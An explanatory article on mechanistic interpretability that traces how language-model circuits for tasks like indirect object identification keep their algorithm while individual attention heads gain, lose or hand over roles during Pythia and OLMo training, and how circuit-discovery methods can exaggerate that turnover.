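# How a circuit's algorithm can persist while its attention heads change during training

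## Heads, circuits and the indirect object task

A language model can keep solving a task by the same sequence of steps while different parts of the network come to carry out those steps. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed a family of models through training and found a clear case of one part replacing another. In one small model, the unit that raised the score of "Friday" after "Thursday" lost that behaviour late in training, just as another unit gained it. They also analysed a different task step by step, and found that the steps stayed much the same at every checkpoint they tested.

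The finding that a circuit's algorithm can persist while its attention heads change bears on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computation a trained network performs. Most studies in the field examine a model at one moment, usually the end of training, but companies often keep training the models they deploy. A description of the algorithm's steps might therefore stay accurate longer than a diagram of particular heads, which may be out of date quite soon.

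### Inside a transformer

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and a token whose logit is 2 higher is about 7.4 times as probable.

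Between input and output lies the residual stream, a vector for each token position to which every layer adds its results. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. At the last position, the final vector is a sum:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embedding}} + \sum \text{(attention heads)} + \sum \text{(MLP layers)}$$

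The embedding is the vector that represents the token. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns the sum into logits. This matrix acts on each term of the sum separately, so a researcher can calculate how much a single head adds to the logit of "Mary", although a normalisation step also rescales the whole sum.

An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one, and it has two separable parts. The first settles where the head attends. The current position supplies a query and each available position a key, and the match between them fixes a weight $A_{ij}$, the attention from position $i$ to position $j$. The second part settles what the head writes, by passing the vector at each attended position through two matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$:

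$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Two heads can attend to the same word and write different information about it into the residual stream, so an attention pattern alone does not show what a head does. An early head's output can also change the query, the key or the content that a later head works with.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which sit alongside the attention heads, transform the vector at each position separately, so they cannot move information from one position to another.

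Researchers label a head by its layer and its position within that layer, counting from zero, so (5,9) is the tenth head of the sixth layer. The label gives only the head's location, so head (5,9) in one model has no particular relation to head (5,9) in another.

Tracking how heads change requires checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at different points in training. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built *Pythia*, a suite of 16 models, for this kind of research. They trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, once each on the Pile, a large public text collection, and once each on a version of it without near-duplicates. The order of the data was the same for all sizes. For each model they released 154 checkpoints: the untrained network, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and every thousandth step up to 143,000. Each run covers about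 300 billion tokens. From step 1,000 onward, neighbouring checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart, so they cannot show anything that appears and vanishes between them.

Much of the evidence on heads that change comes from Pythia-160m, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compares the original training run with nine others that used different random starting weights and data orders. Such comparisons help to separate changes within a training run from differences between runs.

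### The task and the search for a circuit

The task analyzed in the most detail is indirect object identification, or IOI. The model receives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose this task because it makes linguistic sense and has a simple rule, which is to give the name that is not the subject of the last clause. They studied GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model that, like Pythia-160m, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, on sentences they generated from 15 templates.

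The main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to the correct name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences, but its average probability was only 49% because the model also assigned probability to words other than the two names. The logit difference excludes those words, so it measures only the model's preference between the names.

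Tigges and colleagues define a task as a set of inputs, expected outputs and a continuous measure of performance like this one. They define a circuit as the smallest subgraph that is faithful to the model's behaviour on the task. Its nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and its edges are the routes by which one component's output enters another. The circuits found in practice may not be the smallest. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) remark in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that researchers typically test only whether a set of components suffices, without claiming that no smaller set would.

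Testing this requires switching off the rest of the network, which researchers call ablation. There are several kinds, and they remove different things.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, which is an arbitrary value because later layers may depend on the component's average output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and turned to mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of sentences. This removes only the information that varies across the set. They therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. One name always occurs twice in IOI sentences, so averaging over those would have preserved the repetition, which was the information they wanted to remove.

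Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output from a different sentence. For that sentence, Tigges and colleagues used "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". The ablated component then sends a signal for the wrong answer, which is harsher than sending none. The choice of second sentence also determines what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that repeating "Mary" in place of "John", with the first clause unchanged, finds components that track which name is the indirect object and where it appears. Replacing all the names with three unrelated ones is used to find every relevant component.

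The direction of the replacement also determines what the experiment tests. Putting a component's corrupted output into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary, while putting its clean output into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. If either of two heads can do a job alone, corrupting one at a time changes nothing, and a researcher who runs only that test will conclude that neither matters. Restoring either head's clean output in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back.

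Faithfulness measures how much of a model's performance remains when everything outside the proposed circuit is corrupted. Tigges and colleagues ranked edges by estimated importance and searched for the smallest set that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. Wang and colleagues' hand-built circuit reached 87%. These percentages depend on the procedure as well as the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the IOI circuit's score is highly sensitive to how one ablates the rest of the model.

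### Following one route through the model

Ablating a head and measuring the change in the output gives the head's total effect, which includes every later component's response to the ablation. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) uses three nodes to illustrate how this differs from a direct effect. Node A feeds B both directly and through C. A's total effect on B is the change in B when A changes and C responds, while its direct effect is the change in B when only the value passed from A to B changes.

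Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced for attention heads, makes this distinction in a real network. To test whether head (8,6) of GPT-2 small influences where head (9,9) attends, we can use the John and Mary sentence as the original and "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to" as the alternative.

1. Run the model on both sentences and store the output of every head.
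2. Start another run on the original sentence. Hold all heads at their stored outputs for that sentence, except (8,6), which receives its output from the Alice sentence.
3. Let the MLP layers recompute, and record the query that (9,9) would now form at the final word. Since the other heads are frozen, any change in this query came from (8,6) without passing through another head.
4. Run the original sentence once more, setting only that query to the recorded value. Head (9,9) and everything after it compute as usual.
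5. Compare the logit difference with that of the undisturbed model, and average over many pairs of sentences.

If the logit difference drops, the route matters. To measure a head's direct effect on the answer, one uses the end of the residual stream as the receiver instead of the query. The term "direct" is slightly loose because the procedure blocks influence through later heads but not through MLP layers.

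Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes, so that researchers can state a whole explanation and measure how much it leaves out. In a two-layer model, the standard minimal account of how certain heads continue a repeated pattern explained only 28.2% of their effect, and a first refinement raised this to 48.6%. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the effect measured by patching a component also includes interactions, so it depends partly on the state of other components. They prove that these interactions grow with the distance between the clean and the patched activations.

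### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, first finding the heads with a direct effect on the answer, then the heads that influenced those, and so on. They found 26 heads, which they grouped into seven classes. From input to output, these classes find the repeated name, suppress it, and copy the other name.

| Step | Role | Heads in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
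| Find the repeated name | Duplicate-token | (0,1), (0,10), (3,0) |
| | Previous-token | (2,2), (4,11) |
| | Induction | (5,5), (5,8), (5,9), (6,9) |
| Suppress it | S-inhibition | (7,3), (7,9), (8,6), (8,10) |
| Copy the other name | Name-mover | (9,6), (9,9), (10,0) |
| | Backup name-mover | (9,0), (9,7), (10,1), (10,2), (10,6), (10,10), (11,2), (11,9) |
| Works against the answer | Negative name-mover | (10,7), (11,10) |

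The first step, at the second "John", is to detect that the name has occurred before, and where. Duplicate-token heads do this by attending to the first "John" and writing its position. Induction heads do it indirectly. A previous-token head has already marked the word after the first "John" as following that name, and the induction heads match the second "John" to this mark and attend to the marked word.

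At the final word, "to", the S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and pick up this signal. What they write enters the queries of the name-mover heads and steers their attention away from "John". The signal has two parts, one for the position of the first "John" and one for the name itself. By replacing each part separately, Wang and colleagues found that the logit difference is roughly

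$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for an inverted one. Position counts for more than twice as much as identity. With both inverted, the measured logit difference fell to −3.16 and the model favoured "John" about as strongly as it had favoured "Mary".

In the last step, the name-mover heads attend mostly to "Mary", with an average attention of 0.59, and copy what they attend to. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The backup heads take over this copying mainly when the regular name-movers are gone.

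An experiment that changed the wording, without intervening on any head, supports the three steps. If the model works by discarding whichever name is repeated, then repeating both names should make it less accurate. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" cut the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23, and the wrong name scored higher 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. Another mention of "John" did not cause a similar drop. However, the rule as stated gives no answer when both names are repeated, and the model was still right in roughly three cases out of four, so the rule must be incomplete. The 26 heads also do not perform the task alone. Knocking out every MLP layer after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, and the analysis does not establish what those layers contribute.

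A half-trained model might lack the suppression step. If it copied names from the context without discarding the repeated one, it could easily favour "John", which appears twice. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found that the Pythia models go through such a phase, in which their accuracy at choosing between the two names falls well below chance within the first 3,000 training steps and recovers soon afterwards.

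The two negative name-movers seemed odd in 2022 because they lower the score of the correct name. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained that when earlier layers already predict a word that has appeared in the text, such a head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again, and the head lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour accounts for 76.9% of what head (10,7) does across ordinary text. It hurts performance on the IOI task because the strongly predicted word from the context is the correct answer.

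In the Pythia models, copy suppression helps produce the correct answer. Tigges and colleagues found that both names already have high scores when they reach the copy-suppression heads, which then lower the score of the more repeated name, "John". Heads that meet the same definition can therefore have opposite effects on the answer in different models. The Pythia circuit otherwise follows the three steps, though Pythia-160m uses induction heads instead of duplicate-token heads for the first.

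The analysis of GPT-2 small yielded a list of heads and a sequence of three steps that mentions no particular head. Even with the model's weights fixed, lists of different lengths can implement the same three steps. Wang and colleagues compared their full circuit with a simpler one of 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative name-movers and some weaker members of other classes. The simpler circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the whole model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46, although the simpler circuit matched the model less well once the researchers knocked out further heads. The literature uses "circuit" for both the heads and the steps. Tigges and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph, so a model in which one name-mover replaces another has a new circuit. But they also describe the algorithm of "the IOI circuit" as stable while its heads change, which treats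 it as the same circuit throughout.

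## How attention heads lose and take over roles during pretraining

Wang and colleagues worked out the IOI circuit of one fully trained model by hand. Following a circuit through training requires a new analysis at every checkpoint. Tigges and colleagues studied four tasks in six Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at 154 checkpoints per model. They had nearly 3,700 circuits to find, so they needed a fast automatic search. They also had to test what each head was doing, because a head can stay in a circuit while its role changes.

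### Finding a circuit at each checkpoint

All four tasks set right answers against wrong ones, on prompts that small models can handle.

| Task | Prompt | Right answer | Corrupted prompt | Prompts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" | Second "John" becomes "Mary" | 70 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" | A woman's name replaces "Paul" | 70 |
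| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any number from 33 to 99 | Starting year ends in "01" | 200 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" | "key" replaces "keys" | 200 |

For IOI and gendered pronouns, the researchers measured performance by the logit difference. The other two tasks have several right answers, so the researchers subtracted the total probability of the wrong answers from that of the right ones.

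Corrupting edges one at a time is exact but slow. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so a single circuit would take more than 32,000 tests. Tigges and colleagues used a shortcut called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). It estimates the effect of corrupting an edge from gradients, which measure how fast the loss changes as a component's input changes. The loss here is the task measure with its sign reversed. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

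$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of those prompts. The sum runs over $m$ blends of the two prompts, the last of which is the clean prompt. Hanna and colleagues used five blends.

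An earlier version of the method took the gradient at the clean prompt alone, which fails if the loss is flat there. Suppose the gradients at the five blends are 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0, and corrupting the edge changes its signal by 1. The earlier version would give this edge a score of 0, as if it did nothing, while EAP-IG gives it the average, 1.2.

After scoring the edges, Tigges and colleagues added them in order of absolute score and looked for the smallest circuit that met their 80% threshold. They used a binary search over circuit sizes from one edge to 5% of the model's edges, each time testing the middle size and discarding the half of the range that the result ruled out. In GPT-2 small, the upper limit would be about 1,600 edges, and the search would take about 11 tests.

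A binary search is guaranteed to find the smallest passing circuit only if adding edges never makes a circuit worse. Ranking by absolute score includes edges that hurt performance as well as edges that help, so the search can miss a smaller circuit that would have passed.

The shortcut also works better on some tasks than others. For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG circuits levelled off at about 60% faithfulness when the logit difference guided the search, while circuits built from actual interventions soon passed 80%. Tigges and colleagues went back to path patching, which is slower, for their closer study of the IOI algorithm.

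### Scoring what a head does

The search returns components and connections but doesn't show what they do. Tigges and colleagues therefore scored the attention heads in each circuit using a separate test from earlier work for each role.

The copy score identifies name-movers. It is the share of names that a head copies in Wang and colleagues' test, which assumes that the head attends only to the name. The induction score is a head's average attention, in sequences where a block of tokens occurs twice, from each token in the second occurrence of the block to the token that followed it in the first.

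The copy-suppression score compares two ablations of a head on ordinary web text. One keeps only the head's copy suppression, and the other mean-ablates the whole head. Researchers measure how far each ablation shifts the model's predictions using KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. If the first shifts them by 0.02 and the second by 0.10, the score is 1 − 0.02/0.10, or 0.8.

The succession score comes from Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), who in *Successor Heads* described heads that raise the score of the next item in a series, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". They found such heads in models of 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Their test multiplies the matrices along one short route through the model:

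$$M = W_U \, W_{OV} \, \text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

The route runs from a token's embedding $W_E$ through the first MLP layer and the head's matrix $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ to the unembedding $W_U$. The entry of $M$ for "Monday" and "Tuesday" is the amount the head would add to the logit of "Tuesday" if it attended only to "Monday".

A head passes the test for a day if it adds more to the next day than to any other day. For example, it passes for "Monday" if it adds 5.1 to "Tuesday", 3.8 to "Wednesday", 2.2 to "Monday" and less to the other days. It fails for "Thursday" if it adds 4.0 to "Saturday" and only 3.7 to "Friday". A head that passes for six of the seven days and eight of the twelve months scores 14/19, or 0.74. Gould and colleagues call a head a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens in their dataset, which also includes numbers and letters. Tigges and colleagues wrote their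 own version of the test, with numbers, days and months.

The induction score measures only where a head attends. The copy and succession scores measure only what a head would write if it attended to a given token, so a head could stop attending to days of the week altogether and keep a perfect succession score. The copy and succession scores also depend on the embedding, the first MLP layer and the unembedding, which all keep changing during training, so a falling score does not prove that the head's own weights have changed.

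### Heads that changed roles in Pythia-160m

The roles appeared early in training. In most of the models, induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-movers formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, just before or while the models learned the IOI task. The total succession score of the heads in the circuit eventually declined, but performance on the greater-than task, which successor heads support, held up. Tigges and colleagues had expected the roles and performance to change together.

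Tigges and colleagues found that head (4,6) in Pythia-160m became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, having held the role for less than a tenth of the training run. The model's performance on the IOI task did not drop when this happened, though they do not identify any one head as its replacement.

The exchange is clearer for successor heads. Head (5,9), which had been the model's main successor head, lost this behaviour towards the end of training as head (11,0) began to show more of it. The timing suggests that (11,0) took over from (5,9), but Tigges and colleagues report no experiment that removes each head before and after the exchange. Their scores alone don't show that the greater-than task came to depend on (11,0).

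The two heads are also at very different depths. Head (5,9) is in the sixth layer, so six later layers can use its output. Head (11,0) is in the last layer, and Pythia models compute a layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel, so only the final conversion to logits can use its output. If (5,9) was passing "Friday" to later components, (11,0) cannot be playing the same role, whatever its succession score.

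Performance on the four tasks mostly held steady through these changes, and Tigges and colleagues thought self-repair might be part of the reason. Only the smallest model, Pythia-70m, got markedly worse at any task, and this was at subject-verb agreement near the end of training.

Pythia-70m also provides a case in which no head fully replaced another. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a 2026 study of when abilities appear in training, reports that the highest induction score of any head in this model fell from 0.93 to 0.36 at 67 billion tokens. Because this is the maximum over all heads, no other head can have taken over the role at its original strength. The decline in agreement may be unrelated, but a small model has fewer heads that could take over a role.

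### What becomes of the old head

A takeover is easier to establish when researchers intervene on the heads at several checkpoints. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, which follows subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b and in ten training runs of Pythia-410m. To choose between "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", a model has to move the information that "keys" is plural to the last word. In Pythia-1b, two heads moved most of this information early in training, and a third head did so later. Accuracy was 99.0% at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end, so the model largely kept this ability.

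The input to the heads changed much less. Yao and colleagues also identified the MLP neurons that register whether the subject is singular or plural. Some of these neurons mattered throughout training but switched from feeding one head to another. In these cases the new head used an existing signal, and the model did not have to relearn agreement from scratch.

An attention head that loses its role may leave the circuit or take on another role within it. Xu (2026) distinguished these outcomes in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* by studying induction heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its MLP weights for each token. Xu counted a head as an induction head if its attention to the relevant token was at least 50 times what it would be if the head spread its attention evenly.

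By this measure, some of the strongest heads lost the role. OLMoE's head (7,15) fell from 165 times the baseline at the first published checkpoint to 3 times by the end of training. Other heads took on the role later. Head (7,0) of Pythia 1B was not in the early circuit but ended at 113 times the baseline.

Xu then removed the fading heads and measured how often the model still continued a repeated pair of random tokens correctly. The result depended on what the heads had turned into:

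- Three fading heads in Pythia 1B became attention sinks, which direct most of their attention to the first token regardless of the text. Removing them cost 10.2 percentage points of accuracy when the circuit formed. At the end of training, removing them had no more effect than removing random heads from the same layers.
- Head (6,1) of OLMoE fell from 156 times the baseline to 1. By then it attended to earlier occurrences of the current token instead, which is a step that induction needs. Removing it at the end of training still cost 3.1 points.

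A head can therefore fail the test for a role and still do necessary work in the same circuit. The scores of (4,6) and (5,9) in Pythia-160m don't show whether these two heads do such work.

Xu describes the induction ability as stable while the heads change. The ability did survive, but it weakened on this artificial test. Removing the early heads lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points, so accuracy must have been above 10% at that stage. By the final checkpoint, it was only about 4–5%. Xu had one training run per model, and fading heads moved to duplicate detection only in OLMoE.

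A head can later hurt performance on a task it once helped with. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) follows three heads in the same layer. Head (7,4) contributed early, and (7,5) was prominent at step 3,000. By step 32,000, removing either of them improved the model's performance, while (7,2) was still helping at step 143,000.

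### Measuring the overlap between circuits

Single heads may be unusual cases, so Tigges and colleagues also compared whole circuits using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of nodes two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two circuits of 20 nodes each share 15 nodes, each has 5 of its own. Together they contain 25 different nodes, so their similarity is 15/25, or 0.6. A quarter of the first circuit's nodes have been replaced in the second.

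The same score can arise without any replacement. If a circuit of 20 nodes loses 8 and gains none, the similarity is 12/20, again 0.6. In Xu's data, the similarity between the early and final induction circuits was 0.33 in Pythia 1B, 0.33 in OLMo 1B and 0.29 in OLMoE. The low score in OLMo 1B came only from added heads, since no early head dropped out. The final circuit had three heads, so a similarity of 0.33 means that it started with one and added two.

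Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for different tasks in GPT-2 small and found node overlaps of about 0.25 even between tasks with little in common, so a score near 0.25 is low. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems") overlapped by 0.58. The category circuit kept 61% of performance on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit kept only 20% on the category task. An overlap of about 0.6 between two checkpoints is therefore compatible with the circuits working in the same way or in rather different ways.

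Tigges and colleagues found that circuits were more stable in larger models. Their similarity to circuits at earlier checkpoints was higher on average and had fewer sharp drops, while circuits in Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m were the most volatile. This could be partly because larger models have larger circuits, so replacing one node lowers the similarity less. One replacement lowers it to 9/11, or 0.82, in a circuit of 10 nodes, but only to 39/41, or 0.95, in a circuit of 40.

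Large shifts still occurred late in training, most clearly in the gendered-pronoun circuit. Tigges and colleagues describe this task as one that MLP layers mostly handle, with little activity from attention heads. The shifts don't necessarily mean that heads traded important jobs, because node overlap counts every component equally. A head that barely made it into the circuit changes the score as much as one that contributes most of the circuit's effect.

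The curves for these comparisons are smoothed, and the printed formula for the smoothing does not match the description. The text describes an exponentially weighted average over all previous checkpoints, which would be

$$\hat{x}_t = 0.5\,\hat{x}_{t-1} + 0.5\,x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the similarity at checkpoint $t$ and $\hat{x}_t$ the smoothed value. The printed formula has $x_{t-1}$ in place of $\hat{x}_{t-1}$, so it averages only the two latest values. Suppose the similarity is steady at 0.8, drops to 0.4 for one checkpoint and then returns to 0.8. From the drop onwards, the printed formula gives 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, while the running average gives 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75. Either version shows a drop only half as deep as the real one, so sudden changes in the circuits were probably larger than the curves suggest.

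Tigges and colleagues also compared each circuit with the one at the final checkpoint, without this smoothing. The similarity fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next but rose over training. It rose more smoothly when they compared edges weighted by importance, which suggests that many of the fluctuations involve minor parts of the circuit. This comparison doesn't show how much of the remaining fluctuation comes from the search procedure.

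The rise in similarity to the final checkpoint is weak evidence that circuits settle down. Even if a circuit drifted at a constant rate throughout training, later checkpoints would resemble the final one more closely because the circuit would have less time left to change.

### Circuits that grow and shrink

The number of nodes in a circuit also varied. Tigges and colleagues averaged this number over all checkpoints and found that larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations of 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both IOI and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. They attribute this to larger models having more heads that share a role. With only six model sizes, a correlation of 0.6 or stronger in either direction would occur by chance about one time in five, so only the greater-than result is firm.

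Circuit size showed no general pattern within a single training run. Some circuits stayed stable in size and others fluctuated greatly, even while the IOI algorithm appeared unchanged.

Two later studies found that circuits shrink during training. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, the number of components needed to recover 80% of performance on one task fell from 24 at step 1,000 to 13 at step 143,000, despite a rise from 16 to 17 in between. Yao and colleagues counted the neurons needed at the subject position to account for at least half of the agreement behaviour, and this number also tended to fall in the first half of training.

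Overlap between circuits can be misleading when their sizes differ. In Pythia-1b the circuit had 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. All 21 neurons in the middle circuit were also in the earlier one, and 20 of them were in the later one. A stable core persisted while less important neurons dropped out and others joined, but the Jaccard similarity between the first two circuits is only 21/42, or 0.5, which suggests substantial turnover.

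### Attention heads in OLMo-7B

Tigges and colleagues studied models from a single family, each trained on about 300 billion tokens. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of tracking to OLMo-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads and was trained on 2.7 trillion tokens. They tested its recall of 160 facts, such as the capital of Canada or the director of *The Godfather*.

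To find the components involved, they traced each predicted token back through the network and kept only the connections that contributed more than a set amount. Unlike patching, this method does not intervene on the model. They then gave each head a role according to how often it was part of these routes:

| Role | A head qualifies if it is active for more than 10% of |
|---|---|
| General | all tokens in the sentences |
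| Entity | the tokens of the subject and the answer |
| Relation-answer | the answer tokens for one kind of fact, such as capitals |
| Answer-specific | the answer tokens of a single fact |

A head that qualified for several roles received the broadest one, and a head that qualified for none counted as deactivated. These roles describe when a head is active, unlike labels such as "name-mover" or "successor head", which describe what a head does. A head could therefore change its role in this study while performing the same operation on a different set of facts.

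Between the first snapshot, at 20 billion tokens, and the final model, the number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 (11% to 41% of the total). General heads increased from 94 to 233, relation-answer heads from 8 to 78 and answer-specific heads from 11 to 99. Much of the change in this model therefore came from inactive heads taking on roles. Some specialised heads also became inactive again. Heads in layers 10 to 18 changed roles less often than those in earlier or later layers.

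Answer-specific heads changed the most. Hakimi and colleagues report that the set of these heads in the final model had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.2 with the set at "the checkpoint just before the final model". They sampled checkpoints about 21 billion tokens apart up to 838 billion tokens, then skipped to the final model at 2,731 billion. The comparison therefore spans more than two-thirds of the training run and cannot show how much these heads change between checkpoints about 21 billion tokens apart.

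The definition of the role probably adds to the turnover. The dataset has 14 facts about official languages. If a head is active for the answer to just one of them, its average for that relation is 1/14, or 7%, and it counts as answer-specific. If it becomes active for a second, its average rises to 14% and it counts as a relation-answer head. Hakimi and colleagues saw the same overall trends with other thresholds, but a single fact can still change an individual head's label.

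The feed-forward (MLP) layers were steadier. All 32 were active throughout, and most kept a general role. Some moved to relation-answer roles around when the model's accuracy passed 80%, and changes were rare from the middle layers onward.

Hakimi and colleagues caution that they used a threshold of 90% for these layers instead of 10%, and that a whole layer contains so many neurons that some will contribute to almost any token. A layer could therefore look stable even if the neurons contributing within it changed. The agreement neurons in Pythia suggest that individual neurons may also keep their roles. In most of the Pythia-410m runs, Yao and colleagues found that a large core of neurons stayed in the circuit after step 8,000. The median overlap with each run's smallest circuit was 85%.

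In OLMo-7B, a model from another family tested on another kind of task, heads also kept changing after the model had learned to give the right answers. It reached 80% accuracy on facts about places after about 100 billion training tokens, and on facts about people after about 290 billion. But Hakimi and colleagues tracked only which heads were active and for which tokens. They did not test whether the model still got from "Canada" to "Ottawa" by the same steps.

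## How much of the change is produced by the measurement

A search at a later checkpoint may return a different circuit because training has changed the model, or because several circuits in the same model pass the test equally well and the search returned another of them. A Jaccard score compares two lists of components, so it can't distinguish these cases.

### Two faithful circuits in one small network

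*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain scan in which a standard analysis found meaningful activity in a dead fish, gives a minimal example. A network receives an input $X$ that is either 0 or 1. Two nodes each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1:

$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \text{ OR } B$$

The output therefore always equals the input. To test whether A alone is a faithful circuit, we set B to 0. The output still equals the input, so {A} is perfectly faithful, and by the same reasoning so is {B}. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out {A, B} but gives no reason to choose {A} over {B}.

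Suppose a researcher finds the circuit {A} at one checkpoint and {B} at the next, although the network works exactly as before. The Jaccard similarity between the circuits is 0, which looks like complete turnover. The search that Tigges and colleagues used could produce this error because it looks for the smallest circuit above a faithfulness threshold. Nodes A and B would get the same score, so a tiny difference in the weights or prompts could determine which one it kept.

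Both circuits are right on every input, so testing more inputs would not distinguish them, but intervening on the network does. If we force A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1. The circuit {B} leaves A out, so it wrongly predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, and only {A, B} predicts the network's behaviour in both experiments. In a large network, however, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

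Wang and colleagues used a similar example to motivate a test of completeness. They removed the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the whole model $M$, and compared how well each still performed the task:

$$\text{incompleteness}(K) = \left| F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \right|$$

Here $F$ is the average logit difference. A complete circuit has a low score for every set of heads it contains. The circuit {A} fails this test because removing A empties the circuit but leaves B in the network.

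A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads, such as the name-movers, gave low scores. They then built sets step by step to maximize the score, which reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Their simpler circuit did about as badly in this search. Even a circuit built by hand, with backup heads included, can therefore behave very differently from the model when certain heads are removed.

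Real language models can also contain nearly separate circuits for one task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes two subgraphs that both reach perfect accuracy on the IOI task but overlap by only 4.1%.

### Repeating the search on the same model

Measured circuits also vary because researchers test a limited number of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that a component's measured effect depends on the prompt and on how researchers corrupt it, so an average over a set of prompts is an estimate. They resampled the prompts 100 times and reran the whole search each time, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Small changes in the data or the settings led to very different circuits. The search keeps or discards each edge, so a small error in a score near the cut-off can change the circuit.

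Some of this variation comes from the scoring formula. EAP-IG, the method used on the Pythia checkpoints, multiplies the total change in a component's signal by the average gradient. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change in the signal during that step, and add the results. Suppose the signal changes by 1 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 3, and stays the same in the second, where the gradient is 1. EAP-IG gives a score of 2, while the new formula gives 3, which is the actual effect.

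Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts for each task and compared the resulting circuits in four models, including Pythia-160m and Pythia-2.8b. With the new formula, circuits from different sets overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG circuits did. They also found that sentence templates for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small fell into two groups, and that circuits from one group shared almost no edges with circuits from the other. A change in the mix of templates could therefore be mistaken for turnover.

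### Different circuits that do the same work

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the first five words again. The model had to continue with the target. The copying rule was always the same, but the words came from one of four frequency bands in Pythia's training data, or from a control mix of all four.

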